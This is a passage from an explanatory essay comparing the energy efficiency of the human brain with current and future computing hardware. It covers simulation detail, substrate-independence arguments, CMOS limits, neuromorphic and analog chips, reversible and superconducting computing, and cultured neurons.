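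### Must a machine pay for the neurons?

Sandberg was responding to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had estimated in 2015 that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need over 10 terawatts, more than half of the power humanity then used. Popular Science's *How Much Power Does The Human Brain Require To Operate?* (2009) had reported an estimate a million times lower, at least 10 megawatts, from Kwabena Boahen, a computer scientist at Stanford.

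Sandberg's explanation is that anyone can get "any answer you want" by assuming a number of operations for the brain and converting it to energy. Krauss didn't say what model of the brain he had used. At 25 billionths of a joule per operation, Sandberg's average for computers of the time, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations a second, which is more than most estimates of what the brain does. NVIDIA's Rubin chips could perform that many 8-bit operations a second on about 57 megawatts at peak efficiency. These operations are simpler than the ones Sandberg had in mind, but the fall from terawatts to megawatts in about a decade shows that such a figure is a poor guide to what is possible.

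The energy needed to simulate a brain depends as much on the level of detail as on the hardware. A standard model of the currents in a neuron's membrane takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond. A simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and may reproduce the neuron's behaviour well enough, which would cut the energy by a factor of 92. In the summary of his report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimates a less than 10 percent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 operations a second. Simulating a human brain in real time at the Blue Brain simulation's level of detail would take about 4 × 10^23 operations a second.

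Sandberg's main argument goes further. A machine that works directly with the higher-level contents of thought, such as the numbers in a sum, might not need anything that corresponds to billions of neurons firing. The brain shows that thinking can be done on 20 watts, but in that case machines might do the same tasks on far less.

This is right, but Sandberg's clearest examples are sorting and adding, for which people found short procedures long ago. Nobody has a short procedure for recognising a friend's face or knowing when a joke will offend. Today's AI systems do such things with networks of billions of parameters, so they still seem to need something like the brain's many neurons. The saving may be enormous for some kinds of thought and small for others.

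Jacob Cannell expects that dropping the human-like requirement would save little. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that if brains are close to the physical limits, then AI has to become brain-like, because any efficient intelligence would resemble a brain. He expects such an AI to use computing and data much as brains do, and to need something like an upbringing. The success of neural networks, which borrowed from the brain, supports his view. But they train on far more words than any child hears, which counts against his claim about data.

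### Winning by definition

Someone could reply that a machine that uses shortcuts isn't intelligent in the way people are. Stiefel and Coggan come close to this when they say that clever algorithms are not "truly intelligent" because they lack robustness and flexibility. Tests can settle this if it is a claim about what such programs can do, but if it means that only the brain's own processes count as intelligence, then the brain's lead is partly true by definition.

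The size of the brain's lead depends on what "the same processes" means. If a machine only has to predict its inputs and learn from its errors, as many neuroscientists think the cortex does, a chip can do that directly, and it is an open question whether the chip or the brain uses less energy. If the machine has to reproduce the current through each membrane, the chip needs extra energy to simulate currents that occur naturally in a neuron. Reproducing the chemistry at every synapse as well would take far more. The brain uses 20 watts in all three cases, so its lead grows only because the definition requires more of the chip.

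### Does energy tie thinking to its material?

Some philosophers think the strict sense is more than a choice of words. On the usual view, computation is an abstract procedure that many materials can carry out. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) contrasts computation with digestion, which depends on the materials involved. If thinking is computation, it should be possible in silicon as well as in neurons, a view known as substrate independence.

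In 2022, the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that energy requirements undermine this view. Real information processing needs energy, and the amount depends on the material, so information processing depends on the material too. A computation that silicon could perform in theory may be impractical because it would take too much power.

One reply is that this confuses a computation with how a particular device performs it. Chirimuuta's *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) describes Zoe Drayson's version of this reply. Drayson accepts that the physical properties of neurons affect how they process information, but denies that this makes the computation itself depend on neurons. For example, two calculators can do the same sum even if one drains its battery ten times as fast.

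That defends substrate independence as a claim about what is possible, but there are problems with arguing that silicon could have a mind because the brain computes. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, point out that we can describe digestion as a function from undigested to digested food, yet nobody concludes that a stomach is a computer. Likewise, a computer model of the brain doesn't prove that the brain is a computer. Even if it is one, they argue, it doesn't obviously follow that something made of another material could have the same mental states.

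The reply hardly matters for efficiency. Asking which substrate uses the least energy already assumes that materials differ, and Thagard's argument doesn't show which is better. For multiplication, the dependence on material he describes favours silicon.

Chirimuuta tries to show why the brain in particular would take so many resources to copy. She calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description can account for everything the system is known to do, and we could feasibly carry out that description in a fundamentally different material. Her example is an arm used for signalling. If the arm can only be up or down, it sends one bit, and a lamp could send the same code. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, each position carries four bits, but a lamp that only switches on and off can no longer replace the arm. Using more of what a material can do makes the code more efficient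 but harder to transfer to another material.

Chirimuuta expects brains to have used the chemistry of living cells wherever it helped, since they evolved under tight limits on energy. She concludes that human-like general intelligence isn't feasible on digital hardware, because leaving the chemistry out would lose some of the brain's abilities and simulating it would take an impossible amount of power.

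Chirimuuta's argument depends on how much of the brain's chemistry matters for thinking, which neuroscientists haven't settled. She herself cites a drastically simplified model of visual cortex that performed surprisingly well. Her conclusion is about a machine that approximates the brain's algorithms and has consciousness and understanding, which is close to the strict sense of human-like. She leaves room for an "alien" kind of machine intelligence, and says that her argument doesn't show that the brain uses resources optimally. The argument also applies in the other direction, because a design that fully exploits fast, precise transistors would be just as hard to copy in neurons.

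## Could other hardware or living tissue beat the brain?

Most of the comparisons so far are between the brain and AI accelerators already on sale. Engineers expect to improve these chips substantially, and several groups are building machines that work quite differently.

### How much better ordinary chips can get

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule conventional digital chips could ever perform. They considered two main uses of energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them. The energy per operation is

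*E* = *N* (*Q* + *C* *L* *V*²),

where *N* is the number of transistors that switch, *Q* is the heat lost in each switch, *C* is a wire's capacitance per metre, *L* is its average length and *V* is the voltage. The formula assumes one wire for each switching transistor.

None of these numbers is known precisely. A 4-bit operation might need from 30 to 3,000 switches, and the voltage could be between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. At the middle of every range, switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules. Ho and colleagues sampled from the full ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five in either direction. They estimate that this is about 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100.

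NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips peak at 14 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a 340-fold improvement. At the 40 percent yearly improvement reported in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, that would take about 17 years. Progress may be slower, since Sharma points out that Rubin doesn't clearly perform more peak operations per joule than the previous generation. Rubin's main advantage is faster memory.

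*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* gives a minimum of 100 femtojoules per operation and cites Ho and colleagues in support, but their central estimate is much lower. It works out to 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and about 3.4 at 16 bits. By Wilkie Olin-Ammentorp's figures for the brain, a chip that matched that estimate would perform 67 to 670 times as many multiply-and-adds per joule as the brain performs synaptic operations.

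More seriously, the estimate counts only the short wires around the arithmetic circuits. Fetching an 8-bit parameter from main memory takes about 28 picojoules today, at least 100 times as much energy as a synaptic operation. A chip with perfectly efficient arithmetic would save almost no energy if it still had to fetch each parameter for a single user. Such chips are foreseeable and could easily beat the brain on operations per joule, but they need better memory to use less energy per thought than the brain when handling only one request at a time.

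Ho and colleagues also left out analog chips, chips that compute inside their memory, and chips that recover the energy they use. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that such changes might eventually improve energy efficiency by a total of about six orders of magnitude, up to the Landauer limit. It assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits.

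### Chips that work with spikes

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by storing parameters beside the circuits that use them and, in many cases, by computing only when a spike arrives. Intel (2024) combined 1,152 of its Loihi 2 neuromorphic research chips in Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven that has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts. Providing 10^14 synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, drawing up to 2 megawatts in total, although each can run its full network 20 times faster than a brain.

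Intel reports an efficiency of 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, twice Rubin's peak, but that figure probably includes operations that the machine skipped. The test network kept only a tenth of its connections, and only a tenth of its neurons were active at a time, so the machine used about one in 100 of the original connections at any moment. If the 15 trillion does include skipped operations, the machine performed about 0.15 trillion per joule. That agrees with Intel's figure of 380 trillion synapses processed per second at 2,600 watts, and it is less than a twentieth of the low estimate for the brain.

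Skipping operations is a real saving if the network still gives good answers. Intel's test can't show whether it does, because the input was random noise.

The most impressive energy savings come from tasks that suit these chips. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports simulating a worm's nervous system with less than 0.05 percent of the energy that standard software used on a small NVIDIA board, mostly because the simulation ran 1,211 times faster. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) reports that a language model used 18 times less energy on this chip, which has many small processors, than on a GPU when both handled one request at a time. But *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that the same chip's advantage shrank when the measurements included communication with the hardware.

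These savings may not carry over to large models, partly because a smaller share of their neurons may be inactive. A chip that computes only for active neurons can skip up to 90 percent of the work when a tenth of them are active, but only up to 50 percent when half are.

Spikes are also a slow way to send precise numbers. If a neuron represents a number by how many spikes it fires, it needs up to 15 time steps for a 4-bit number and 255 for an 8-bit one. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) estimated that using spikes in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, would save 85 percent of the energy in the smallest model but 65 percent in the largest. The saving fell because the larger models needed more time steps.

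Engineers can't get around this by running spiking models on GPUs. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compared a spiking language model with a conventional one of similar size on the same GPU. The spiking model used roughly 2.8 joules per token and the conventional one 0.9, because the GPU had to update the spiking neurons step by step. A company switching to spiking models would therefore have to change its hardware at the same time.

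Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to suit the chip. Nearly all its parameters take one of three values, so it can add and subtract where other models multiply. From a preliminary test of one part of the model, they estimated that it would use 0.405 joules per token, about half as much as similar-sized models on a small GPU board. But it averaged about 40 percent on a set of language tests, compared with 51 percent for one of the models on the GPU board, which had 500 million parameters.

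Neuromorphic chips already exist, and for now they do best when little is happening and there is only one stream of input. In *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, Riaz gives the example of cameras whose pixels respond only to changes in a scene. Riaz expects neuromorphic hardware to work alongside GPUs instead of replacing them.

### Keeping the whole model on the chip

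IBM's NorthPole is a digital chip that copies the brain's layout but not its spikes. Each of its 256 cores has its own memory, and all of a model's parameters stay on the chips while the model runs. In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) ran a model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards, which produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts.

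NorthPole reportedly produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as the GPU setup with the fastest response, an H100 handling one request. The researchers couldn't measure how the GPU's power changed with batch size, so this figure may be too high. Compared with an L4, a more energy-efficient GPU, handling 64 requests at once, NorthPole produced only 2.2 times as many tokens per joule. It was still far faster for each user, taking about one millisecond per token, compared with 46 for the L4.

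DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, later measured whole servers running a model with 8 billion parameters. They used 10 kilowatts to produce about 10,300 tokens a second. The table compares these results with the estimate for Loihi 2:

| Hardware | Model parameters | Requests at once | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
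| Loihi 2, estimated | 370 million | 1 | 0.41 |
| Small GPU board | 400 million | 1 | 0.72 to 1.2 |
| H100 card | 3 billion | 1 | 1.7 |
| L4 card | 3 billion | 64 | 0.052 |
| NorthPole cards | 3 billion | 28 | 0.024 |
| NorthPole, whole servers | 8 billion | 28 | 0.97 |

An ordinary L4 GPU processing enough requests at once used an eighth as much energy per token as Loihi 2, on a model eight times as large, so batching can matter more than brain-inspired hardware. Measured efficiency also depends on which components are counted. The 84 NorthPole cards in the last row draw at most 55 watts each, so the rest of the servers use more than half of the 10 kilowatts.

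At two tokens per word, the last row works out to 1.9 joules per word, compared with 6 joules for a talking person's brain. Each user also gets about 180 words a second, over 50 times the speed of speech. Existing NorthPole hardware can therefore produce fluent text faster and with less energy than a person, though an 8-billion-parameter model can't do the range of work that people do.

Larger models are difficult because each chip holds only 224 megabytes of memory. A model with 120 billion parameters needs 440 cards in two racks. Olin-Ammentorp's low estimate for the brain's synapses is 59 terabytes, which would take about 263,000 chips to hold.

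NorthPole also needs to serve several users at once to be efficient. The model's layers are spread over a chain of cards, and a single request keeps only a few cards busy at a time. The six servers draw about 3.7 kilowatts when idle. If they served one user at the same speed, that idle power alone would use about 10 joules per token, or 20 per word, more than three times what a talking person's brain uses per word.

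### Analog memory

Analog memory arrays could further reduce the energy used to move data. Like the analog hardware in Hinton's argument about mortal computation, they store parameters as conductances, so the component that holds a parameter also multiplies by it. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, describe a component that sets its conductance by changing the structure of a small piece of material. Its precision approaches 6 bits, slightly better than the 4.7 bits estimated for a synapse.

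Precision, efficiency and density are hard to achieve together. The arrays usually need converters to turn their currents back into digital numbers. If a conversion takes 1 picojoule and the array sums 1,000 products before each one, conversion adds only 1 femtojoule per product. If the array sums only ten products, conversion adds 100 femtojoules per product, which could cancel the energy saving.

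Storage could be much denser than in NorthPole. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes an analog array, built from the kind of flash memory used in phones, that holds 4.8 million parameters per square millimetre, about ten times NorthPole's density at 4 bits. At that density, a model with 100 billion parameters would fit on about 26 chips of NorthPole's size, but 10^14 synapses would still need about 21 square metres of silicon.

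According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, designs beyond conventional digital chips could use 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation. A synaptic operation takes roughly 30 to 290 femtojoules, so analog chips might match or beat the brain on this metric. Their advantage would be greatest when processing a single request, because that is when conventional chips waste the most energy fetching parameters. But the 1 to 100 femtojoule range is a target for complete systems, and a good memory component doesn't show that engineers can build a whole system that meets it.

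*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes going further and building analog hardware that can run only one model. Most of the model's parameters would be fixed in the hardware, so designers could choose whatever arrangement used the least energy. Replacing the model would mean replacing the hardware, however. Companies now release new models every few months, so such hardware would suit them only if models improved more slowly or the hardware became very cheap.

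### Recovering energy instead of losing it

A conventional chip charges a wire suddenly and later lets the charge drain away. Each time it charges a wire of capacitance *C* to a voltage *V*, it loses ½*CV*² as heat. If the voltage instead rises steadily over a time *t*, much longer than the circuit's natural charging time *RC*, the loss is only about

(*RC*/*t*) *CV*².

Taking 20 times the natural charging time reduces the loss to a tenth, and taking 200 times reduces it to a hundredth. The circuit can then return most of the stored energy to the power supply by lowering the voltage just as slowly.

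To keep the loss low throughout a calculation, the chip also needs reversible computing. It can keep its intermediate results until it has the answer, copy the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to clear everything else. This takes extra steps and memory. The power supply also has to recover energy efficiently, and Ho and colleagues say engineers would have to redesign circuits substantially so that signals arrive at the right times.

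Running slowly also takes more hardware. The 200-kilowatt machine in the earlier example cost $20 an hour for electricity and $137 an hour for accelerators, servers and network. If reversible circuits did the same work with a tenth of the energy but ran at a tenth of the speed, the owner would need ten times as much hardware. That would save $18 an hour on electricity and add over $1,200 an hour for hardware. To break even, the owner would need reversible hardware that cost about a ninth as much per chip.

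A reversible chip can use less energy per step by running more slowly, but transistors leak current even when they aren't switching, and a slower step gives them longer to leak. Beyond some point, slowing down increases the energy per step. This could limit the savings from running a chip as slowly as neurons, even though a reversible chip running at 1,000 steps a second could take a million times as long over each step as an ordinary chip.

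In 2025, Vaire Computing, a start-up that works on reversible chips, made a test chip that recovered some of the energy in its circuits. Running a language model would take far more than such a small circuit. Modest energy recovery may be foreseeable, but a large reversible machine that uses less energy than the brain is so far only physically possible. It could have that advantage in uses where speed and size hardly matter.

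### Superconducting computers

Superconductors carry current without resistance, so superconducting wires lose very little energy. Superconducting circuits use switches called Josephson junctions, which consist of two superconductors separated by a thin barrier and can switch in a few trillionths of a second. Most designs have to run at about 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero.

In 2020 Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University described a small processor with about 20,000 junctions that change state gradually to save energy. Each junction used about 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per operation, half the Landauer limit at body temperature. This doesn't break the limit, because the processor runs at 4 kelvin, where the limit is 75 times lower than at a room temperature of 300 kelvin. The refrigerator also uses energy, and even a perfect one releases 75 joules at room temperature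 for each joule of heat it removes at 4 kelvin. This exactly cancels the benefit of the lower limit, so cooling a computer can't reduce the minimum total energy for erasing a bit.

Real refrigerators need several hundred watts or more to remove one watt of heat at this temperature. Ayala and colleagues still estimated that, with cooling included, processors like theirs could be about 80 times as efficient as conventional ones. The start-up Snowcap Compute said in 2025 that it was aiming for about 25 times the performance per watt of the best existing chips.

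Size is a bigger obstacle. NorthPole has 22 billion transistors, about a million times as many switches as the Yokohama processor, and superconducting memory is also hard to make dense. A small refrigerator that cools to 4 kelvin draws kilowatts even if the computer inside uses almost nothing, so a machine that did the work of one person would use more energy than a 20-watt brain. A data centre could share the cooling among thousands of users. Superconducting computers could be faster than the brain, and perhaps more energy-efficient at a large scale, but one that could run human-level AI is at best a distant prospect.

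### Neurons in a dish

Researchers can also grow living neurons on a chip whose electrodes stimulate the cells and record their spikes. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled where the ball was, and the activity of two groups of neurons moved the paddle. The cells received a regular pattern of stimulation after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss. The neurons' rallies became longer within five minutes.

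Chiel and colleagues think this approach shows some promise. A later study by researchers from the same company found that the cultures improved more than several standard learning programs did when all had played only a little. If that holds for harder tasks, living tissue could have an advantage in data efficiency. But the cultures improved only slightly at Pong and were still very far from playing it well. Cortical Labs has since shown neurons playing the shooter game Doom, though also much worse than a skilled person does.

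Other groups use brain organoids, small lumps of tissue grown from stem cells. In 2023 Feng Guo's group at Indiana University played recordings of eight speakers to an organoid as patterns of electrical stimulation. An ordinary computer program then identified the speaker from the organoid's response about 78 percent of the time. Because the program did part of the work, the result doesn't show what the tissue can do alone.

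Cultured neurons use little energy, but keeping them alive takes a lot. In 2025, Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a device that feeds neurons, removes their waste and keeps them warm for up to six months. The company says a rack of 30 uses 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts per device. At the brain's average energy use per neuron, the 800,000 neurons in each device need 0.2 milliwatts, so the equipment uses about 160,000 times as much power as the cells. At the same power per neuron, a culture with as many neurons as a human brain would need over 3 megawatts.

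Larger cultures could share equipment, much as the human body supports the brain's 86 billion neurons on about 80 watts beyond the 20 that the brain itself uses. But organoids don't have a proper blood supply, so cells in the middle begin to die once an organoid is more than a few millimetres across. They also lack the senses and detailed wiring of a developing brain. Existing machines made from cultured neurons do only very simple tasks. Even if cultured neurons could one day think like people, they would show that neural tissue works outside a body, not that a different substrate can beat it.

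### A larger or better-fed brain

A bigger brain made of the same kinds of cell is likewise a different design in the same substrate. Energy use per neuron varies little between the mammals that Suzana Herculano-Houzel compared, so a human brain with twice as many neurons would probably need about 40 watts. It would be more efficient only if it did more than twice as much useful thinking. Long-finned pilot whales have almost twice as many neurons in the neocortex as people do but don't have human-like intelligence, so extra neurons aren't enough on their own.

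Giving the brain more energy might help more than making it larger. By Lennie's estimate, spikes and the synaptic currents they cause use only about 13 percent of the human cortex's energy, and the cortex needs most of the rest no matter how little its neurons fire. If the whole brain divided its energy the same way and nothing else changed, neurons could fire twice as often on 22.6 watts instead of 20. The brain would then perform about 1.8 times as many synaptic operations per joule.

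More spikes don't always produce more thought, because each spike carries less information when many neurons fire at once. But Lennie's figures also suggest that the energy supply lets only about a tenth of the cortex work at a time. A brain with a larger energy supply could keep more regions working at once without making any of them busier. If those regions did something useful, the brain would get more thinking from each joule with the same neurons and wiring. This calculation relies on one uncertain energy budget, and nobody has tested it, but it gives a specific reason to doubt that the human brain is the most efficient possible use of neural tissue.
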